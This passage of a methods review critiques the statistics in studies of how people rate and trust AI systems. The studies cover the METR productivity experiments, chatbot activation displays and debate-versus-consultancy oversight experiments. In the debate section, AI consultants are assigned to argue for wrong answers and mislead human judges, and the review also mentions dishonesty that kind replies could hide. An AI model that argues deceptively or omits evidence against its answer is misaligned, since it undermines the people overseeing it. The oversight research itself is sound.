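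After the three tasks, ratings fell among people whose model had been oversold and rose among those whose model had been undersold. The undersold group also used better models on average, because the weakest model could not be undersold. Morabito and colleagues accounted for this and still found that ratings changed more when the mismatch was bigger. They conclude that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. Their average change scores show that the groups moved towards each other, but not how far apart they ended up.

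The quality of people's work depended on which model they used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. Quality didn't detectably predict how their ratings changed. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect link. Ratings rose more among people who said the model met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and among those who came to feel more capable of doing the tasks (0.47 and 0.36).

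These stronger links are partly to be expected, because people were asked similar questions twice. The quality score was also noisy. GPT-5 marked the work, and its marks correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. A modest link between quality and changes in opinion could easily have gone undetected. Even so, researchers who compare two models or two explanations should describe both in the same neutral words and ask participants what they expect before they start.

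### Five days with a chatbot

Ratings can also rise as people spend more time with a system. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a questionnaire in another, and no personal information in the control group.

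Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, or nearly 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Feelings of closeness rose by 0.15 points per session. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of these trends. The control group's chatbot kept no information from one day to the next, so it can't have become more competent by getting to know participants. They may have learned to use it better or grown used to it.

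Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases to repeated exposure, but everyone chatted and answered the questions every day, so the study can't separate the effect of chatting from that of being asked repeatedly. A group that answered the questions only on the first and last days would help separate the two. Ratings of how appropriate the responses were stayed flat, so people did not simply give higher numbers to everything.

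In the conversation logs, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations increased the number of personal details they shared by about 0.25 per session, against 0.16 in the control group. But the two groups' ratings of their conversations' depth and intimacy rose at similar rates. This result was exploratory, and someone can share more details without having a more intimate conversation, but researchers would not have seen the difference in sharing from the ratings alone.

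### Developers who misjudged the effect of AI

Experience with a tool doesn't necessarily correct people's beliefs about it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks. The programmers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

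The programmers forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even if the true increase were 2%, their later estimate would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

The programmers did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, the people who worked alone in the study by Chromik and colleagues kept their high ratings until they saw their results. The measured effect also relies on self-report, because it comes from the times the programmers recorded for each task. They were evidently better at reporting how long one task took than at estimating how much time AI had saved them overall. Researchers who can't run a full experiment may therefore do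 better to collect many small, concrete reports than one overall impression.

The slowdown result is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten programmers from the first study took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But the objective measure had become unreliable too. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their times hard to record.

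The programmers' forecasts may still give some indication of which tasks benefit most, even if they are wrong about the size of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had forecast a substantial saving, against 6% overall. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimates.

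METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI multiplied the value of their work, and published the results in May. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents rated March 2025 in retrospect, so the apparent growth could partly reflect a belief that AI must have become more useful. METR's own staff reported smaller benefits than any other group it examined. METR leans slightly towards thinking that they knew about the earlier misjudgements and corrected for them, but they may also have corrected too far or done work that AI helps with less. The survey didn't measure the actual benefits, so it can't show whether the staff's answers were more accurate than everyone else's.

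## Analysing a change in ratings, with two chatbot studies

Suppose researchers show half of a group of overseers an explanation of a model and show the other half nothing, then ask everyone to rate their predictive ability before and after a chat. Ratings rise by 0.5 points with the explanation and by 0.2 without it. Before crediting the explanation for the 0.3-point difference, the researchers need to know how often a gap this large would arise by chance between two groups treated alike. To find out, they have to test the difference between the two increases, which many studies don't do.

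Two studies by Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab show how much can depend on this. In both, some people saw a display of a chatbot's internal state, and everyone rated their own predictive ability and their trust in the chatbot before and after using it. One study found that people with the display ended up trusting the chatbot more, and the other found that people without it became more confident in their predictions. Both results are weaker evidence about the display than the researchers suggest.

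### The display and the two designs

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the activations that go with empathy, the researchers ran a model with instructions to be empathetic and with instructions to be cold, and subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other. The result is a direction, v. A new text with activations a then gets the score

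s = (a · v) / (|a| |v|),

which is positive if a points towards empathy and negative if it points the other way. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 roughly matches the most extreme level they could produce with prompts written for that purpose. The display was a circular chart, with a longer wedge for a stronger trait. (This formula is from the later study, and the earlier one used a slightly different version.)

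In the design study, *Neural Transparency*, 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. They answered the self-rating questions and predicted the chatbot's level on eight traits. Then 42 saw the display for their prompt, while the other 38 saw only a list of trait definitions. Everyone chatted for ten minutes and answered the self-rating questions again.

The drift study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 participants, who used prompts written by the researchers. Each person had two ten-minute chats, one with a formal, compliant assistant and one with a bold character willing to play any role. Half chatted with the formal assistant first. Nobody had a display in the first chat. In the second, 81 people still had no display, 85 had a fixed display computed from the system prompt, and 80 had a display that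 updated after every turn and flagged the trait that had changed most. Before each chat, people read the system prompt and predicted six traits. After the chat, they rated the same traits based on what they had seen. They answered the self-rating questions at the start of the study and again after both chats.

The self-ratings in both studies were three seven-point items.

| Item | Design study, after the chat | Design study, change | Drift study, change |
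|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the chatbot's behaviour | No detectable difference (p = .525) | No detectable difference (p = .159) | Controls +0.41 (p = .046), display users "no increase" |
| Predicting negative behaviour | No detectable difference (p = .440) | No detectable difference (p = .543) | Not reported |
| Trust | 5.60 with the display, 5.13 without (p = .042) | No detectable difference (p = .437) | Controls +0.27 (p = .014) |

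The p-values for the design study come from comparing people who had the display with people who didn't, while those for the drift study come from comparing the control group with itself at an earlier time.

### Higher trust without a detectably larger rise

The design study's abstract says that the display "significantly increased user trust", and Pataranutaporn repeats this in MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work. The claim is based on the ratings after the chat, but trust did not rise detectably more among people who had the display than among people who didn't.

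The two results are consistent because the display group was already more trusting before anyone had seen the display. The researchers found that this earlier gap was not significant (p = .193) and concluded that they could attribute later differences to the display. But a p-value of .193 shows only that random assignment quite often produces a gap that large, not that the groups were equal.

Medical statisticians advise against testing for such gaps between groups in the earlier rating. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, call the tests meaningless because, when researchers assign people to groups at random, any earlier gap is known to be due to chance. Harvey, Glinsky and Chu (2026), in *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, give the same advice to people planning clinical trials. How much a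 gap matters depends on its size and on how strongly the earlier rating predicts the later one.

The design study's test statistics allow a rough estimate of the gap in trust before the chat. If the trust ratings were as spread out before the chat as after it, the display group started about 0.30 points higher. It finished 0.47 points higher, so only about 0.17 points of the gap arose after people had seen the display.

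The ratings after the chat support the claim that people with the display ended up trusting their chatbots more than people without it. These ratings are also some evidence that the display raised trust, because the researchers assigned it at random, though part of the gap existed before the chat. The results don't support the claim that trust grew more with the display, because the researchers detected no difference in change scores between the groups. That isn't evidence that the display had no effect on trust, because a study of 80 people can't measure such a small difference precisely.

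The p-value of .042 is also weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because it was the only one below .05 among seven comparisons of the two groups' final ratings or changes in ratings. If the display had no effect and the seven tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below .05 about 30% of the time. The questions overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

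### Adjusting the later rating for the earlier one

A better analysis uses the earlier rating to predict the later one, and asks how much the display adds:

later rating = c + b × earlier rating + d × display + error

Here display is 1 for people who had it and 0 for everyone else, c is a constant, and d is the estimated effect. For two groups this works out as

d = (gap after) − b × (gap before).

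Setting b to 0 ignores the earlier ratings, and setting it to 1 gives the same answer as comparing changes. When analysts estimate b from the data, the estimate is usually between 0 and 1. Because of regression to the mean, people who give unusually high first ratings tend to give more average ones later, so subtracting the whole earlier gap removes too much.

In the reconstruction of the design study's trust ratings, b comes out at about 0.53. The three analyses then give these results:

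| Analysis | Value of b | Estimated effect on trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later ratings only | 0 | 0.47 | 0.02 to 0.92 |
| Changes | 1 | 0.17 | −0.26 to 0.60 |
| Later ratings adjusted for earlier ones | 0.53 | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.69 |

The adjusted analysis suggests that the display probably raised trust by about a third of a point, but it may have had no effect. This is more useful than "p = .042" or "p = .437" because it gives a size and a range.

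Adjusting for the first ratings is also the most precise of the three analyses. If both ratings have the same spread and correlate at r, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 for later ratings alone, 2(1 − r) for changes and 1 − r² for the adjusted analysis. At r = 0.5, comparing changes is no more precise than ignoring the first ratings, while adjusting reduces the variance by a quarter. At r = 0.8, the three values are 1, 0.40 and 0.36, so the choice between comparing changes and adjusting matters much less. In a randomised study, any of the three is defensible if the researchers choose it in advance, but choosing after seeing all three results would let them report whichever they liked best.

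Change scores cause another problem when researchers ask whether the people who were most confident at first lost the most confidence. The first rating is part of the change score, so the two are correlated even if the display has no effect. If both ratings have the same spread, this correlation is −√((1 − r) / 2), where r is the correlation between the two ratings. When r is 0.5, it is −0.5. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* shows that this artefact disappears if analysts plot each change against the average of the two ratings, again if the spreads are equal. Its formulas are for continuous measures, and a seven-point rating is only roughly continuous.

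### Significant in one group and not in the other

The drift study does not directly compare the groups' changes in self-rating. It reports that controls' ratings of their own predictive ability rose significantly while display users "showed no increase", and describes this pattern as consistent with the display tempering overconfidence. Public accounts state the effect less cautiously. For example, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, a summary on the Media Lab's website, that transparency "reduced overconfidence".

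In a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other. Within the previous two weeks, he had seen the mistake of assuming otherwise in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. The mistake is still common. Wheeler (2025) writes in *The difference between models drive time vs fatality edition* that it is one of those he criticises most often as a peer reviewer. In his example, one effect is 0.5 (p = .01) and another is 0.3 (p = .13), each with a standard error of 0.2. The difference is 0.2, with a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, so the data give no reason to think that the effects differ.

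Bland and Altman measured how often the mistake produces a false finding. They simulated 10,000 trials with two groups of 30 people, in which both groups truly improved by the same amount. In 37% of the trials, the improvement was significant in one group and not in the other. A direct comparison that adjusted for the first measurement found a significant difference in 4.6% of the trials, close to the 5% that a valid test should give.

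If each group's separate test has a probability P of reaching significance, two groups with identical true changes will give mixed results with probability 2P(1 − P), which has a maximum of 50% when P is one half. For three groups, the probability is 3P(1 − P), with a maximum of 75%.

The drift study had three groups of about 80 people. Suppose that self-rated predictive ability truly rose by 0.41 points in all three. Each group's test would then have had about an even chance of reaching significance, so roughly three quarters of such studies would have found a significant rise in some groups but not others. About one in eight would have found a significant rise only in the control group, as the drift study did.

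A rough calculation shows what display users' ratings would have had to do for the groups to differ. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that the researchers used a paired t-test (a test of whether people's average change differs from zero) and that changes were equally spread out in every group. For 81 people, an average change of 0.41 with p = .046 implies a standard error of about 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 1.82. The standard error of the difference between 81 controls and 165 display users is then

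1.82 × √(1/81 + 1/165) = 0.25.

To be significant at the 5% level, the difference has to be at least 1.97 times its standard error, or about 0.49 points. Display users' ratings would therefore have had to fall by about 0.08 points on average.

| Display users' average change, if it were | Controls' change minus theirs | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.39 | 0.02 | −0.47 to 0.51 | .94 |
| 0 | 0.41 | −0.08 to 0.90 | .10 |
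| −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.98 | .05 |

The top row is included because a rise of 0.39 in the ratings of a group of 80 or 85 people would have just missed significance. If the researchers tested the two display groups separately and "no increase" means no significant increase, display users could have gained almost as much confidence as controls. Anyone with the participants' ratings could replace the assumed changes with the real ones and run the direct comparison.

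The same arithmetic is more favourable to the study for trust. The controls' rise of 0.27 points had a smaller standard error, so if the display users' average had not changed, the difference between the groups would have been just large enough to be significant (p = .04). But this would mean that the display kept trust from rising, whereas in the design study trust was higher with the display.

Testing groups separately can also hide a real difference. Bland and Altman describe a trial in which patients awaiting surgery received either simple or detailed information about the risks. The original analysis tested each group's change in anxiety separately. A direct comparison, adjusted for initial anxiety, showed that patients given detailed information ended up significantly more anxious. In the drift study, the display may likewise have restrained people's confidence, but the separate tests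 can't show whether it did.

The design study did compare the changes directly, and its result does not support the idea that the display tempers confidence. The two groups' changes in self-rated predictive ability did not differ detectably (p = .159), and the signs of the test statistics show that ratings rose more with the display than without it. The two studies had different designs, since participants in the design study had written their own prompts and rated how well they could predict unintended behaviour. Still, anyone who takes the pattern in the drift study as evidence that displays curb confidence has to explain why the difference was in the opposite direction in this earlier study by the same team.

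### A first rating that came too late

The drift study's first self-ratings have another problem, which a direct comparison of changes would not solve. Participants gave these "before" ratings after going through instructions that taught the display groups, but not the controls, to read the chart, so the groups had already been treated differently.

People who have just learned that a chart will reveal the chatbot's traits might feel better able to predict it. Suppose this raised display users' first ratings to 4.3, while controls started at 4.0 and both groups finished at 4.4. Ratings would rise by 0.4 points among controls and 0.1 among display users, even though the display had made no difference to final confidence. Learning about the chart could equally have made people less confident, which would bias the comparison the other way.

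Adjusting for the earlier rating doesn't help, because the display may already have affected that rating. The safest analysis is to compare the final ratings of the three randomised groups and report an interval for each difference. Harvey and colleagues recommend taking all baseline measurements before assigning people to groups, which would have avoided the problem. In a study like this, researchers could ask the questions before giving the instructions, or teach everyone to read the chart and then show it to only some of them.

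### Turning trait ratings into an error score

Even a clear difference in self-ratings would not show that the display reduced overconfidence. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds ability, so the claim also needs a measure of ability. Both studies compared people's trait ratings with the activation scores and used "calibration" to mean how close the two were.

In the drift study, people rated six traits from −10 to +10, and the researchers divided the ratings by ten. The error for each person is the root mean square of the six differences:

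RMSE = √( Σ (rating − score)² / 6 )

Squaring makes a large miss on one trait count for more than several small ones. Here is an invented participant, with positive numbers for the trait named and negative numbers for its opposite:

| Trait | Rating | Score | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Robotic | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
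| Romantic | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Toxic | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sycophantic | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.16 |

The squares add up to 0.95, so the RMSE is √(0.95 / 6) = 0.40. This participant got the direction of every trait right and put all six in the right order, but someone who left every slider at zero would have an RMSE of 0.27 and would appear better informed. Halving every rating would have reduced the participant's RMSE to 0.07.

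A large error can therefore mean that a person misunderstands the chatbot, or only that the person's ratings are more extreme than the scores. This affects how to read the design study's most quoted finding, that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits, meaning that their average prediction differed significantly from the average score. (The researchers left out a sixteenth trait, toxic, because it never appeared in the scores.) People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. But for all 15 traits, people who predicted a higher level also tended to have chatbots with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They evidently knew a good deal about which prompts produce a more empathetic chatbot, even though their predictions were too high.

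The scale may explain some of the excess. A score of 1 meant the most extreme level that specially written prompts could produce, but people who rate a chatbot 9 out of 10 for honesty are probably comparing it with chatbots they have used. The researchers suspect that converting people's coarse ratings to the range of the scores made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

Some of the scores also measured their traits poorly. The researchers checked the scores by asking a language model to write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, then measuring how much of the variation in scores the intended level explained. It explained 73% to 90% for empathy and four other traits, but only 56% or 57% for encouragement and sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. People seemed to overestimate four desirable traits, and the results for three of them (encouraging, honest and factual)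 depend on these weaker measures.

In the drift study, people with either display had errors 0.36 standard deviations lower than controls after the chat (p = .008). Based on the spread of errors in the first chat, this is a reduction of about 0.06, or a little over half a point on a slider from −10 to +10. Errors in the first chat averaged 0.6 to 0.7, so display users were still far from the scores. The study also reports an average error of 0.33 for display users, in a passage about individual participants. This figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, especially since the same passage gives a participant with an error of 0.53 as an example of low error.

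The reduction in error could come from a better understanding of the chatbot or from learning how large the scores usually are. Participants who see on the chart that a friendly chatbot scored +0.08 for empathy have a reason to move all their sliders towards the middle. To separate these explanations, researchers could report how often people get the direction of a trait right, and whether the traits they rate highest have the highest scores. Halving every rating would not improve either measure. Researchers could also report the error of a hypothetical participant who leaves every slider at zero.

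### Reading the score off the display

The display showed people the same scores that the researchers later used to mark them. This is clearest for the predictions people made before the second chat. They rated six traits from the system prompt, and the display beside the form showed the scores for that prompt. Errors were 0.49 standard deviations lower with the display, the largest of the study's effects on rating error. The researchers fairly describe this task as mainly a check that people could understand the chart. In a simulation test, researchers avoid the problem by explaining some items and testing people on others.

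The ratings after the chat are harder to dismiss. The researchers scored them against each trait's average over the whole conversation, which no version of the chart showed. They argue that participants can't have copied the answer, because they had to combine what they saw over ten minutes. They also point out that controls spent the same time on the same tasks, so practice can't explain the difference between the groups.

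The argument about practice is sound. The one about integration shows that people had to do more than copy a number, but not that they understood the chatbot. Someone could ignore every reply, watch the empathy wedge hover around −0.4, enter −4 and get an excellent score. That would take attention and memory, but only to average the displayed values. The task could be even easier for people with the fixed chart, because the score they saw at the start would be a reasonable guess at the average of any trait that hadn't changed much.

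The instructions also weaken the researchers' defence. The researchers asked people to "rate the activation level" of each trait, without specifying which part of the conversation to judge. To people with the chart, "activation level" plainly describes what the chart shows, but people without it had to judge by how the chatbot seemed to behave. The two groups may therefore have answered different questions, only one of which the researchers scored.

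The updating display beat the fixed one when the researchers compared ratings with the average score (p = .037), but not detectably when they used the starting or final score. They name the average as their main measure because the task called for an overall judgement. This is reasonable, but they did not preregister the choice, so readers can't check that they made it before seeing the results. Both displays beat having no display on all three reference scores, so that finding is more robust. The benefit came mostly from chats with the role-playing character, whose scores people found harder to match.

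The study has no measure that properly matches either self-rated predictive ability or the claim about overconfidence. The ratings after the chat concern behaviour that people had already seen, and display users could see the scores when they made real predictions. To find out whether people had learned anything they could use without the display, the researchers could have added a third chat in which nobody had it, or asked people to predict the chatbot's replies to new messages.

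### When a reader and the score disagree

One participant in the drift study, P224, asked the role-playing character for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 had the updating display but paid little attention to it, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded". P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the maximum empathy rating of +1, but the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38.

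The researchers count this as a failure by P224. The difference of 1.38 on this one trait would produce an RMSE of 0.56 even if the other five ratings were perfect. But the researchers also write that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If "empathetic" describes how a chatbot treats the person it is talking to, P224 was probably right and the score was wrong or measured something else.

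The researchers could reply that the score detects a tendency inside the model that its words don't reveal, and that the display is meant to expose such tendencies. This would be very valuable for traits such as dishonesty, because a dishonest reply may look just like an honest one. It is less clear what a hidden lack of empathy would mean if every reply is kind. The claim would also need evidence, such as chatbots with negative scores and kind replies becoming colder later in the conversation. Without such evidence, a disagreement between the score and a careful reader is equally a reason to doubt either one.

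The study's checks don't settle whether the scores are accurate for conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote 100 system prompts for each trait, at ten levels of intensity. The intended level explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for all six traits, a clear improvement on the design study. Human validators also labelled the prompts' levels, and the researchers compared these labels with the intended levels. But nobody rated conversations, and scores that are correct for a system prompt such as "be cold and dismissive" may still be wrong for a friendly exchange about audiobooks.

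A figure of 90% across ten levels is also less informative about small differences. If a set of real conversations covered only three neighbouring levels, with the same amount of random error in the scores, the level would explain only about 42% of the variation. The sycophancy score raises a similar doubt. When Claude wrote messages designed to draw out sycophancy from the assistant, the assistant's sycophancy score rose by only 0.06 on average, compared with a rise of 0.66 in its empathy score when the messages were designed to draw out empathy. Ratings of the replies would show whether the assistant resisted flattery or the score is insensitive to it.

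The other cases are mixed. P146, who had the fixed display, noticed that it showed a slightly empathetic chatbot while the replies seemed "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and rated empathy at −0.7. This rating was close to the actual score, which had dropped to −0.65 partway through the conversation and stayed low, although the fixed display didn't show the drop. P229 expected an empathetic chatbot, saw an updating display on which the score averaged −0.46, and gave a final rating of −0.4. P229 may have noticed that the chatbot was cold or may have deferred to the display. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how people reached their ratings, and they make no claim about how common each kind is.

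The first chat, in which nobody had a display, gives a broader reason for doubt. People's ratings moved further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 with the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 with the role-playing character. The researchers conclude that seeing a chatbot's output doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. But people normally learn something about a chatbot's manner by talking to it. If talking to it moves their ratings away from the reference score, the score may not be a good measure of that manner.

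Independent readers could help resolve this by rating the transcripts for each trait without seeing the scores, the display or the participant's own ratings. Several readers would rate each transcript so that the researchers could check how well they agree. The researchers could then compare participants' ratings with both the readers' average and the activation score. If the display brought participants' ratings closer to both, it would have helped them judge the chatbot's behaviour. If it brought their ratings closer only to the score, they would mostly have learned to read the display. If the readers also rated P224's chatbot as kind, most of that error of 1.38 would come from the score.

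## Confidence of people who judge AI answers and arguments

Overseers often have to decide whether an AI's answer is right when they can't fully check it. For example, a hospital manager might have to accept or reject a model's reading of a contract that only a lawyer could assess. Researchers study such decisions by giving people questions they can't reliably answer alone, showing them answers or arguments from an AI with more knowledge, and asking how sure they are of the answer they choose.

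In a debate, two AI models (or two people standing in for them) argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer. Researchers usually pick that answer at random so that it is wrong about half the time. Supporters of debate hope each side will expose the other's false claims, whereas a consultant arguing for a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it.

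Some researchers ask judges for a probability only at the end. Others also ask after every round, or ask at the start to separate what the judge already believed from the effect of the arguments.

### Early debate experiments

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters and consultants had the full text and could show short, verified quotes from it. Nineteen people, most of them university debaters, took part in 413 sessions, and GPT-4 argued in place of people in 163. Judges gave a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, decided when to stop, and then learned the right answer.

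| Who argued | Sessions | Accuracy | Final calibration error (ECE) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, in a debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One person, as consultant | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| Two AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| One AI consultant | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The last column is the score that judges tried to maximise, log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1, and only judges of human debates did better than that on average. With human consultants, judges were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24. Without the penalty for extra rounds, they would have averaged between −1.0 and −1.1, while equally accurate judges who always gave their chosen answer a 74% probability would have averaged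 −0.83. The difference came mainly from judges being very sure of wrong answers.

In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they gave a probability of 90% or more. Even in human debates, judgements with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Some of this may be due to the questions, since debaters who had read the stories rated the official answer as debatable or wrong in about 13% of cases. Michael and colleagues estimate that accuracy could not have gone much above 92.5%, so a judge who said 99% was likely to look overconfident however well she had followed the debate. Human debates had a lower ECE, but they were also the largest sample, and ECE tends to fall as samples grow.

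Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took questions from the same collection but had GPT-4 Turbo do all the arguing. Twenty-one judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, giving their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Their Brier scores were also better with debate, where they tended to be underconfident. In the debates that judges only read, the 65% of judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. This implies that the other 35% were right about 77% of the time, so judges were less accurate when they were less confident, but still more accurate than their confidence suggested.

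These results don't show that AI debaters make people more cautious than human debaters do. Khan and colleagues' scale stopped at 95%, so a judge who was certain and nearly always right would look underconfident, and nobody could report 99% confidence, which counts heavily against a judge who is wrong. The researchers also selected their judges from a group of 30, based on how well they agreed with each other and how clearly they explained their answers.

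### Confidence before and after hearing the arguments

Judges in these experiments had little reason to favour either answer at the start. By contrast, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about it and selected 68 judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

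The researchers used 121 factual claims, including one that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. For each claim, a judge answered "true" or "false" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and gave a new answer and confidence rating. The results cover 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

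| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Brier score from always stating the overall accuracy | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |

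Debate improved judges' Brier scores and consultancy made them much worse. Confidence rose with both, so no one could tell from the rise alone which method had helped or which judges had good reason to be surer. Among mainstream judges who were wrong before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with a consultant and 9.9 points with a debate. Among sceptical judges who were right before and after, it rose by 10.4 points with a consultant and 16.7 points with a debate.

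Suppose two groups of judges are 70% sure at first and right 60% of the time, and both end up 85% sure. Accuracy rises to 70% in the first group and stays at 60% in the second. Confidence has risen equally in both groups, but the Brier score has gone from 0.25 to 0.23 in the first and from 0.25 to 0.30 in the second. Even the first group is now overconfident by 15 points, up from 10.

Rahman and colleagues describe the improvement with debate as better calibration, but a little over half of it comes from higher accuracy. The judges' score, where lower is better, fell by 0.041, and it would have fallen by 0.023 if they had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the worsening came from poorer calibration. After a consultancy, judges would have scored better by saying 50% every time, which gives 0.25. After a debate,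 they did only slightly better than that and were still overconfident in their ratings above 80%.

The rating scale probably made all these scores worse. Like the certainty scale in Xue and colleagues' video study, it started at 0 instead of 50, and some judges gave ratings of 40 or less. The published figures imply that their first answers were right about half the time (49% before consultancies and 57% before debates), so they probably meant that they were guessing. A correct guess adds 0.64 to the Brier calculation if it is rated 20, but only 0.25 if it is rated 50. Judges used the same scale with both protocols, so it is unlikely to explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

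The outcome of a consultancy depended heavily on the judge's first answer. When the consultant argued against it, judges changed their minds in about 60% of sessions. They switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong, so they could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent but still gave up about half of the right answers that consultants argued against. When a consultant supported a wrong first answer, judges kept it 81% of the time. Judges gave in to disagreement more often than they resisted it, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with judges "frequently triggers resistance".

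Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer talked them out of 60% of their right answers, compared with 39% for sceptics. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a non-significant difference. But a direct test did not show that debate helped one group more than the other (odds ratio 1.55, 95% interval 0.87 to 2.74), so the benefit may be similar for both.

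The study's main weakness is that the researchers didn't randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy. Everyone did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges began with similar accuracy and Brier scores under both protocols, so the debate judges did not simply know more about COVID-19. But they had more practice, and careful people may learn more from any argument. The fall in scores after consultancy doesn't depend on comparing the two protocols, since it was measured in the same judges on the same claims.

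### What the judge believed at the start

Real models are right more than half the time, and the people who check them usually know it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore studied people who knew that the model was right on most questions but not all. The model was right on three out of four.

In one experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after seeing it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more over the whole task when it was right. About 74% of their final answers were correct, no better than if they had always agreed with GPT-4. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an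 AI's answer got 73% right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer (odds of 3 to 1) only because she knows how often the model is right. She then finds a web page that confirms one definition in the model's answer. If she would find such a page 90% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, the odds should become 3 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 3.4 to 1, and her confidence should rise to 77%. If it rises to 90%, she has treated the page as three times as likely to turn up when the answer is right as when it is wrong. Most of her final confidence comes from the model's reputation, and much of the rest comes from evidence she would probably have found even if the answer were wrong.

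Another possible explanation is that, on some questions, online sources point to the same wrong answer that GPT-4 gave, which would make even an unbiased person more confident in it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a larger group look into the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and check whether they become confident in the same mistakes. But hiding the answers may not remove their influence, because judges can often guess them.

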